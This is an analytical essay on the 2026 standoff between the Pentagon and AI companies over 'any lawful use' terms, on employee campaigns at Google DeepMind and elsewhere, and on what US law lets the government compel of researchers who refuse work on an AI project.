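Early in 2026 the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to accept terms allowing the government "any lawful use" of their systems. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day. Google signed one in April, despite petitions from hundreds of its staff and an attempt by one employee, Alex Turner, to get the company's chief scientist to threaten to leave.

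### The demand and the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. Only the contract enforced these limits; Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no way to switch it off.

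In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to remove most but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws without AI in mind. In a leaked memo that Lovely quotes, Amodei wrote that the government can legally buy location records and other private data from brokers, and that AI could turn these into profiles of citizens' movements and loyalties. He added that late in the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if it deleted one phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk, the use that worried Anthropic most.

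On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Amodei until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

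*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, an Axios report, quotes a defence official on why the Pentagon was still talking to the company: "we need them and we need them now." Anthropic's Claude was then the only model in use on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon was like an employer whose key employee threatens to leave, and it was already looking for substitutes. It had just signed a contract with Elon Musk's xAI and was speeding up its talks with OpenAI and Google.

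On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Trump announced the ban at 3.47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Soon afterwards Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

### Whether Anthropic's staff influenced the refusal

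Before the deadline, outside commentators speculated that some Anthropic staff would resign if the company gave in, as Kahn (2026) reported in *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises*. Kahn named no employee who had threatened to do so, but the idea was reasonable. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought commercial pressure was diverting it from its mission.

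Amodei would probably have made the same decision without any threat to resign. He had already called for firm limits on both uses in an essay published in January. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, suggested that Anthropic may also have feared setting a bad example for future versions of Claude, which will learn from news about the company.

However, Anthropic does sometimes back down. Shortly before the deadline, it dropped a promise not to train any model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards, saying that its competitors were not waiting. Yielding to the Pentagon would have been a second retreat within days, and managers may well have wondered how many of their staff would accept it. Staff opinion probably made it harder for Amodei to change his mind, but there is little reason to think it determined his original decision.

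### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin ruled for the company provisionally in March and finally on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond first, and had no real evidence that it would sabotage its own model. She also noted that officials' behaviour was odd if they believed their own accusations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" to a contract. She also cited press reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, by April.

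The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of Anthropic could justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the same two judges upheld the designation, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, and the third dissented, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

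On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain under one law, although a judge has found that it misused the other.

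### The companies that signed

OpenAI said its deal protected the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Beatrice Nolan reported dissent among OpenAI's staff, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. In May, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought the contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the text.

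Staff pressure and the loss of customers plausibly both mattered here. In the formula for when an employer or government concedes, the damage to OpenAI's reputation (*s*) was large. The concession (*K*) was small because OpenAI could ask for better wording and still keep the contract.

Eight companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, eventually agreed to lawful-use terms. Michael said the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single AI supplier. Anthropic's refusal had shown officials how much they relied on Claude, and they used the following months to make any later refusal less disruptive. An early threat to refuse gives the government time to prepare, whether it comes from a company, as it did here, or from its staff. Still, Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the government kept seeking its newest model.

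### Turner's plan

Google was still negotiating in February. Turner, a research scientist at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had begun a campaign over another matter in January. He began it after federal immigration officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to their department. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July, Turner recounts that he thought petitions and even a mass walkout of ordinary engineers would fail. AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he first imagined organising ten of them and then decided that he might need only one.

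Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had been roughly its thirtieth employee and had helped lead work on Gemini, its main AI model. Dean had publicly criticised the immigration officers, and in 2018 he had signed a pledge to take no part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that if Google signed an "any lawful use" contract, Dean would have to leave to keep that pledge.

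Relying on one person avoided the difficulty in Granovetter's model, since Dean would not have to wait for anyone else to go first. Turner also thought a larger group would be easy to break up, because Google could offer some members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and the rest, unsure of one another, would stay. But the plan would fail if Dean was unwilling.

Turner wrote to Dean on 9 February. Dean suggested that he email the chief executives of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud, none of whom replied. Dean also agreed to have lunch with him in March.

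Turner was at an AI ethics conference in Paris when he read about Hegseth's ultimatum. He asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to make a public statement. Russell told the closing session that the association running the conference would probably poll its members about supporting Anthropic, but according to Turner, it never did.

### The petition and the court brief

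On 26 February Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging the industry to stand by Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He noted their names and approached them privately about a petition, because he understood that Google discouraged organising in its large internal channels. With help from a few friends, he collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division in a day or two.

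The petition asked Dean, rather than Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed Anthropic's two limits. Turner wanted Dean to feel responsible for the outcome and to know that colleagues would support him. Many signatories also opposed warrantless surveillance of foreigners, but the organisers left that out of the demand to improve its chances. Turner later regretted conceding the point before anyone had asked them to.

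In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. Eighteen of them worked at DeepMind, and Turner had recruited eight of those. He also approached Dean, who signed. Dean was the most senior person at Google to side publicly with Anthropic. Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos urging the company to file its own brief, as Microsoft did, but Google never filed one.

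Turner believes that the brief made the Pentagon more hesitant about Google, and a former official told The New York Times much the same. The Pentagon's worry was that Google might be an unreliable supplier, which is different from a refusal by Google. By Turner's account, senior managers kept assuring him that the company would not sign. He wrote them a memo explaining why he thought it would, but it persuaded none of them.

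### The draft framework and the lunch

Turner expected Pichai to answer with vague promises if Dean simply asked for a better deal. So he took several days' leave and wrote a 25-page proposal that Dean could put to Pichai. Several senior colleagues indicated they would back Dean if he took a stand.

The proposal would bar Google's AI from systems that select and attack targets unless a person had appropriate control over each attack. It would also bar using the AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on people not already under investigation. A neutral auditor would check the AI's use in weapons. If the government demanded "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal opinions behind the intended uses and decide case by case.

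Turner proposed that a review body of seven senior staff, chosen by the chief scientist, advise on each contract. To make this easier to accept, he gave Google's cloud division two of the seats and limited any delay to ten days. He also included clauses that he expected to bargain away. The body could not have blocked a contract, but any decision by Pichai to override its advice would have been disclosed in a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff, who could then have decided whether to stay. The safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a state project would be stronger, because it would have a legal power to say no.

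Turner met Dean on 17 March at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. He suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not revealed what else they discussed.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not reply until Turner reminded them, and then one referred him to more junior colleagues. Those colleagues seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions.

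In late April Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including classified work. Turner found out from a group chat at 11.45 at night. Under the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply. Google has no right to veto the government's decisions. It must help adjust the model's safety settings if the government asks. Bullock thought this made Google's terms more permissive than OpenAI's.

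Turner found that he could no longer work, and resigned. He had no other job lined up and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

### What Turner inferred about Dean

Turner does not know whether Dean threatened to leave, but infers that he probably never did. If he had, Turner would expect the contract to contain at least some binding limits, and it contains none. Dean also stayed at Google.

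The evidence fits other explanations too. Dean may have threatened to leave, failed to persuade Pichai and then stayed, or he may have argued against the deal privately without making a threat. The lack of binding limits would prove little if the Pentagon was refusing them to everyone. But OpenAI seems to have obtained some, which makes Turner's guess more likely. If Dean had pressed as hard as he could, Google could probably have obtained at least the limits OpenAI did.

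Turner goes further and thinks Dean could have stopped the deal. That is much less certain, because Google had more to lose than in 2018, when giving up Project Maven cost it a small contract. After 27 February, its executives had also seen the government try to cut its rival Anthropic off from every military contractor. Anthropic told the appeals court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Google had many more government contracts and was also fighting antitrust cases.

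In an invented example, Pichai thinks that Dean's departure would cost Google $4 billion and that there is a 50 per cent chance of it if Google signs. The expected cost of signing is then $2 billion. If refusing means only losing a $200 million contract, Pichai refuses and Dean stays. But if he also sees a 10 per cent chance that the government will retaliate against a refusal in a way that costs Google $30 billion, the expected cost of refusing rises to $3.2 billion, and he signs.

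The government can weaken the bargaining power of staff at one company by punishing another. The label on Anthropic raised *K*, the loss Google would suffer by giving Dean what he wanted, without making Dean easier to replace. A president who ran an AGI project through private companies could use the same method to stop their managers from giving in to researchers.

The signing also left Google's staff with fewer chances to refuse, since the military now uses a general model where staff cannot see what it does with it. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that improvements he had worked on might now help to harm people. He would have to stop improving Gemini to be sure of avoiding that.

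### Letters, a union and a hidden strike

Lovely describes a joint letter in which nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 OpenAI employees opposed the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. A letter across two companies was a sensible answer to the usual argument that if one company refuses work, a competitor will take it. But the signatories did not say what they would do if their employers ignored them, and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

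In April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work drew the line in the wrong place. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the one against Maven. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said many colleagues had not heard of the letter or even the contract, because Google had never announced the deal internally.

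DeepMind's British staff then voted to join a union, the first such vote at a leading AI company. They wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to injure people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They were considering "research strikes" if Google refused. Staff would stop work that might significantly improve products such as Gemini, but continue minor updates so that managers would not notice who was taking part.

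Unlike the letters, a research strike would aim at *m*, the delay, and the strikers would keep their salaries. Secrecy would protect them from dismissal but also weaken the strike. Research often goes slowly for ordinary reasons, so managers might not be able to tell how much the strike was slowing it, and would have little reason to make concessions to end it. The strikers also could not see who else had joined, so someone willing to join only after 50 colleagues had done so would not know when that had happened. The union could announce the strike and keep the names secret, but then no one else could verify how many had joined.

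### The people who left Google

In June a Google director resigned over the military contracts, saying the company's management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Turner identifies him as René Mayrhofer, who worked on the security of Android, Google's phone software. As of mid-July, Turner knew of nobody else who had left because of the deal.

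Two DeepMind researchers followed in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to safely deploy AI in classified settings or later develop superintelligence. His remarks appear in a Chinese account of the BBC's report, 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"), whose title quotes the other researcher, Sofia Liguori. Liguori had been using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She also objected to Google's contract with the Israeli government. She stopped work the day after Google's deal with the Pentagon became known, by combining sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. In her resignation letter she urged her colleagues to "stay human".

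All these people left after Google had signed the deal, so their departures could not prevent it, and none was likely to delay the Pentagon's use of Gemini. They could still speak in public. Liguori said that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she criticised it anyway. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits her with helping to make Google reverse its gagging of former staff. OpenAI had made a similar concession in 2024. Both companies gave former employees more freedom to talk about their work but did not change the work itself in response.

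### The July letter on pacing AI

The largest joint action by AI researchers in 2026 was an open letter unrelated to the Pentagon. In late July, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They warned that AI progress might speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country could safely slow down alone. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when it appeared and 1,224 by the next day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

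OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early count found that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of DeepMind's. The percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, which include many people who do no research.

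The letter asked for the means to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown, so people who disagreed about the danger could sign it. Szilard softened his 1945 petition for the same reason. Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety institute, complained that the wording played down the risk of human extinction. The companies also had little to lose by endorsing it, because any limits that followed would apply to their rivals too.

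The letter is weak evidence about how many researchers would refuse to work, because nobody threatened to resign if the government did nothing. But it does make a refusal easier to organise. A researcher on a state project who had signed in July, or read the list of signatories, would know of hundreds of others who thought the work might one day have to slow down, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos had no such list.

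### Who should decide

Hegseth thought Anthropic was trying to take a decision that belonged to elected leaders. When he announced the ban, he wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His objection has some merit, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not Amodei or Dean. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, admitted in an article quoted by Kahn that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon a fighter aircraft and then choose its missions.

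Michael said that at a meeting in December Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call the company if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could not realistically wait for such a call during an attack. Thayer (2026) criticised Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for giving too little weight to this kind of uncertainty, but he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business.

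That concession is close to the first reply, that no one is obliged to build a weapon. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any supplier. The remaining dispute is over whether a company may attach conditions to something it does sell. Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons resembled an aircraft maker's warning not to fly in weather it has not tested the aircraft in. Its condition on surveillance was more political, because the main worry was that Claude would do the job too well. The comparison with Lockheed Martin is harder to answer in that case.

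The reply works best for individual staff who simply leave. An engineer who resigns makes no decision for the armed forces, which can hire someone else. Turner, however, hoped that the threat of losing one man would change what Google sold to the government, and he would have been pleased if it had succeeded against the wishes of an elected president.

The harder researchers are to replace, the more their refusal works like a veto, though voters never gave them one. They may be wrong about the danger, and they could also use their power against the people responsible for safety, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But until the government has trained replacements, it could take that power away only by forbidding the researchers to leave.

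The second reply is that Congress has not set the rules. Rozenshtein argued that it should, and complained that a defence secretary and the head of a start-up were settling the terms by haggling, "with no democratic input and no durable constraints". The phrase "any lawful use" permits by default uses of AI that Congress has not yet considered, such as the purchase of Americans' data from brokers. Turner's proposal took account of this, and would have let Google drop its standards once Congress had passed substantial laws on the same subjects. Hegseth could answer that where Congress has not legislated, an elected president still has a better claim to decide than a company does.

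The justification for refusing to work on a state AGI project would depend largely on what Congress had done. If Congress had created a safety board by law and the president ignored the board's vote, staff who stopped work would be supporting a decision that elected legislators had provided for, and it would be odd to call that undemocratic. If Congress had instead debated the danger and voted to continue, researchers could still refuse to take part, but they could no longer claim to be defending the law.

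## What US law lets the government compel

US law gives the government few ways to stop civilians from leaving a job, but several ways to make them worse off if they do. Suppose a president has overridden a safety board's vote to halt a training run, and a manager on the state AGI project tells a researcher to restart the run. If she wants to refuse, her options depend mainly on who employs her and whether she holds a security clearance.

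| | Company employee | Cleared contractor | Federal employee | Officer on active duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the service accepts her resignation |
| Refuse the task | Yes, but the company can usually dismiss her | Yes, but she may lose her job and her access | Safe only if the order would break a law, rule or regulation | Only if the order is unlawful |
| Strike | Usually legal, but she may lose her job | Usually legal, with the same risk | A crime | A crime |
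| Explain why in public | Yes, except for trade secrets | Nothing classified | Nothing classified | Nothing classified, and no contempt for the president |
| Work elsewhere | Yes | Yes, but perhaps never again in a cleared job | Yes, with some limits on foreign governments | Only after the service releases her |

### A company employee

The company employee has the most freedom. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery and "involuntary servitude", except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court applied it to a farmhand who had signed on for a year, taken a $15 advance and left after about a month. Alabama law treated his departure as evidence of fraud. The Court struck that law down because it used the threat of prison to keep people at work. In a similar case from Florida in 1944, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that workers' usual defence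 against bad treatment is "the right to change employers". Hirschman later called this exit.

The researcher can resign at once. Her employer may sue her for money, for example to recover a retention bonus, but a court will not order her back to work. If she works in California, as many leading AI researchers do, she can also join a competitor, because the state's courts refuse to enforce most non-compete clauses.

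A scientist has less protection if she stays and objects than if she resigns. A company can generally dismiss someone who refuses a task. Federal labour law protects strikes over pay and working conditions, although employers may hire permanent replacements. A strike over what the company builds, or who will use it, has a weaker claim to protection. The law makes an exception for people who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions", but the conditions must be at the workplace, and the Supreme Court requires objective evidence of the danger. No court has decided whether a model that might escape human control would count as such a condition.

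If a strike threatens national health or safety, the president can ask a court to suspend it for up to 80 days. Truman first used this power in March 1948, against a threatened strike at the atomic laboratory in Oak Ridge. Eighty days might be enough to finish a training run. But the statute does not require any individual to work without consent, so a researcher could still resign while the injunction kept her union from striking.

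### The Defense Production Act

A president who cannot stop a researcher from quitting may still be able to give orders to her employer. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, and three of its original seven parts, called titles, remain. Title I lets the president direct companies' work, Title III lets him pay for new production, and Title VII contains definitions and other powers.

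Most recent uses of the Defense Production Act have involved money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (October 2026) described $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $50 million for electricity transmission, from $1 billion that Congress had set aside the year before. On an AGI project, the government could use such money to build data centres or pay a second company to take over from the first.

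The power to compel comes from section 4511(a) of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*. Its first clause lets the president require that defence contracts "take priority" over other work, and require anyone he finds capable to accept and perform them. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended for AI works through this clause. The clause excludes "contracts of employment", so the president can order a company to train a model for the government before it serves other customers, but he cannot use the clause to order an engineer to work for the company.

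The second clause lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, and it has no exclusion for employment. Congress added "services" only in 1991. A government lawyer would have only a weak argument that an engineer's labour is a service the president can allocate. Congress is unlikely to have protected employees in the first clause and exposed them to conscription in the second without saying so. Courts also try to avoid interpretations that raise constitutional problems, and compulsory civilian labour would raise a serious one under the Thirteenth Amendment.

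Self-employed consultants are a harder case under the first clause, since their contracts are not contracts of employment. On a literal reading, the president could order a consultant who knows how to keep a training run stable to accept a government contract. But the Thirteenth Amendment would probably protect the consultant too.

So the government can require a company to do work that its staff are free to abandon. Suppose a company has 15 engineers who can keep a very large run stable, the government orders it to finish the run by June, and 12 of them resign. The company must still put the order ahead of its other work. It can offer more pay, move people from other teams and hire replacements. If it still cannot finish by June, under the regulations it should offer the earliest date it can meet. The Act punishes wilful disobedience with up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000,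 but a company that has tried hard to replace its staff has not wilfully disobeyed.

The order would still change the managers' behaviour. An executive who sympathised with the 12 engineers could no longer cancel the run to keep them, and might worry that prosecutors would treat any encouragement as an attempt to evade the order. The engineers, who could have hoped to persuade their company before the order, as Google's staff did over Maven, would now need to persuade the president.

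Title VII of the Defense Production Act could help the government replace scientists who resign. It allows the president to form voluntary agreements with companies, and rival companies might lend engineers to the project under such an agreement. Those engineers would also be free to resign, but some might not object to the work.

### Supplying a model and retraining it

The government's legal position also depends on what it orders the company to supply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguished two demands that Hegseth might have made. The first was to provide the existing Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use. The second was to retrain Claude to remove the safety behaviour it had learned.

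If the government asked only for new terms, it could argue that the model was the same product, with the same files and abilities. Anthropic could answer that it sold nobody a Claude without usage limits, so the government was ordering something new. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation clause, which lets the president set conditions, arguably favoured the government. But he noted that presidents have hardly used the clause since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to interpret it.

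Forced retraining would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and the Defense Production Act does not clearly let the president order one. Rozenshtein compared it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI relied on an older, vaguer law, so the government would have a better case under the Act, which does give it power to compel. It could also cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what values to train into a model, but the courts have not settled that question.

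Rozenshtein was writing about a company's rights, but his distinction also matters for its staff. The government could run a finished model without most of the people who built it, but retraining one takes months of skilled work by people who can leave. The staff therefore have the most leverage over an order to retrain, which is also the kind courts are most likely to block. A court case and mass resignations could also reinforce each other, since a judge might suspend the order long enough for the engineers to find other jobs.

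Hegseth never tested these arguments and instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made the company give in. Because disobeying an order carries criminal penalties, a company that received one would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend it.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Congress has always given most of the Defense Production Act an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The main powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026.

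Congress renewed them for only ten weeks. A clause in a stopgap spending law replaced that date with 11 December 2026, according to the text in the U.S. Congress's record for 1 September. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that the president signed it on 2 September. The Act was therefore still in force in the first week of December, with only days left. The power to form voluntary agreements with companies has no expiry date.

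Congress is considering a longer renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The new condition would restrain a president less than it appears to, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

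### What a clearance does to someone who leaves

Most researchers on a state project would need a security clearance even if a private company paid them. A cleared contractor can resign as freely as any other company employee, but the clearance weakens her threat to resign because it limits what she can say and where she can work afterwards.

To get access to classified information, a scientist must sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds her for life. If her work involves the most sensitive intelligence, she must also submit anything she writes about it for government review before she publishes. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, skipped this review for his 1977 book on the fall of Saigon, and the government sued him. It accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still let it take all his profits from the book.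 In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the review system by five former officials, who had complained of long delays and vague rules.

The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for giving national defence information to someone not entitled to have it, and judges have not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, a contractor who sent reporters a single classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, was sentenced to five years and three months. A researcher could lawfully announce that she had resigned over safety, but she could not lawfully describe a failed safety test if it was classified, and the project's managers could tell reporters that she had misunderstood.

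The government can also withdraw a scientist's security clearance. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance, partly because of old criminal convictions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not decide whether Egan was a risk. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judging the risk is the executive's job. Lower courts have since read the ruling broadly. People can still bring some constitutional claims, and contractors usually get a hearing inside the executive branch, but few can expect a judge to restore their access.

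Oppenheimer lost his clearance after a month of hearings, but a president can act much faster. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief who had contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, where Krebs then worked, pending a review. Krebs left SentinelOne a week later. A company with government contracts might therefore hesitate to hire someone who had publicly quit a secret AGI project.

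Many of the best-paid jobs in AI now require no security clearance, so a leading researcher would lose less by giving up a clearance than a weapons designer would. That could change if the government took over the leading laboratories. If a researcher could earn $1 million a year on cleared projects but $400,000 outside them, losing her clearance would cost her $6 million over ten years. It could also end her career in training the largest models if every laboratory able to train them did secret work.

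Clearances affect two terms in the formula for when a government concedes. They lower *p*, the chance that staff will leave, by worsening their outside options, and *s*, the political damage, because those who leave cannot give their best evidence. They do not reduce *m*, the delay, because revoking the clearance of someone irreplaceable does not make her easier to replace. Revoking it before the work is finished may even be self-defeating, since she could not return if the government later accepted her demand.

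### A federal employee

If the government employed the researcher directly, she could resign on any date she chose, and her agency could not refuse the resignation. If she stayed but refused the task, she would have somewhat more protection than company staff. Federal law forbids agencies from punishing employees for disobeying an order that would require them to break a law, and in 2017 Congress extended this protection to orders that would require them to break a rule or regulation.

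If Congress had made the safety board's approval a legal condition for training, an order to restart the run without that approval would probably be illegal, and the researcher could refuse it and keep her job. If the board's authority came only from the president, he could change the rule and then give the order. Even with a statute, she would be taking a risk by refusing, because the Justice Department might already have declared the override lawful, and she would not find out whether a tribunal agreed until months after her dismissal.

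A scientist employed by the federal government cannot legally strike. Anyone who strikes against the government loses the right to work for it and can go to prison for up to a year and a day. A federal court upheld this ban in 1971 in a case brought by postal workers, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision. Federal labour law also forbids unions to call slowdowns, so a hidden "research strike" like the one DeepMind's British staff considered would be dangerous for government researchers.

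The law is less clear about resigning together. One person who leaves for good is clearly not on strike. But if 200 researchers resign on the same day and offer to return once the president grants their demand, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that they are striking. They would be safer if each of them intended to leave for good, though a president who cannot get them back has less reason to make concessions. They could also reduce the legal risk by announcing their demand and departure date in advance and working normally until then.

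### What whistleblower laws protect

The researcher may prefer to report the danger to someone with power over the project. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who reveal lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A failed safety test could easily count as such a danger.

For unclassified information, the protection can extend to disclosures to the press. In 2003, during an alert about hijackings, federal air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money. His agency later dismissed him for revealing sensitive security information. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015 because the disclosure was prohibited only by the agency's regulations, not by a statute.

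MacLean would have lost if the plan had been classified. An employee with classified evidence must take it to an authorised recipient, such as the agency's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal staff. In some cases she can also go to Congress. The Act does not cover the CIA, the NSA or other intelligence agencies. The president can also exclude other units whose main work is foreign intelligence, so he might try to put an AGI project in that category.

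Intelligence staff have separate protections, which Congress extended to their contractors in 2018. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has 7 days to pass it to Congress's intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that the law did not cover it. Congress got the complaint only after the inspector general told the committees it existed and the dispute became public.

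Employees of defence contractors have similar protection when they report to certain officials or members of Congress, although it does not allow them to reveal secrets to anyone without clearance. The law also forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report. But someone who thinks this has happened must generally appeal within the executive branch, where the president's appointees make the final decision.

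The researcher could use these channels without resigning, and they could bring her evidence to people who can hold hearings or cut off funds. They would not stop the training run while officials considered her complaint. They also rely on inspectors general, whom the president can remove. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

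### A commissioned officer

An officer on active duty can offer to resign, but she remains in the service until it accepts her resignation. If she leaves her post for good before then, military law treats her as a deserter. New officers usually commit to eight years of service, part of it in the reserves. The president can also suspend departures during some mobilisations.

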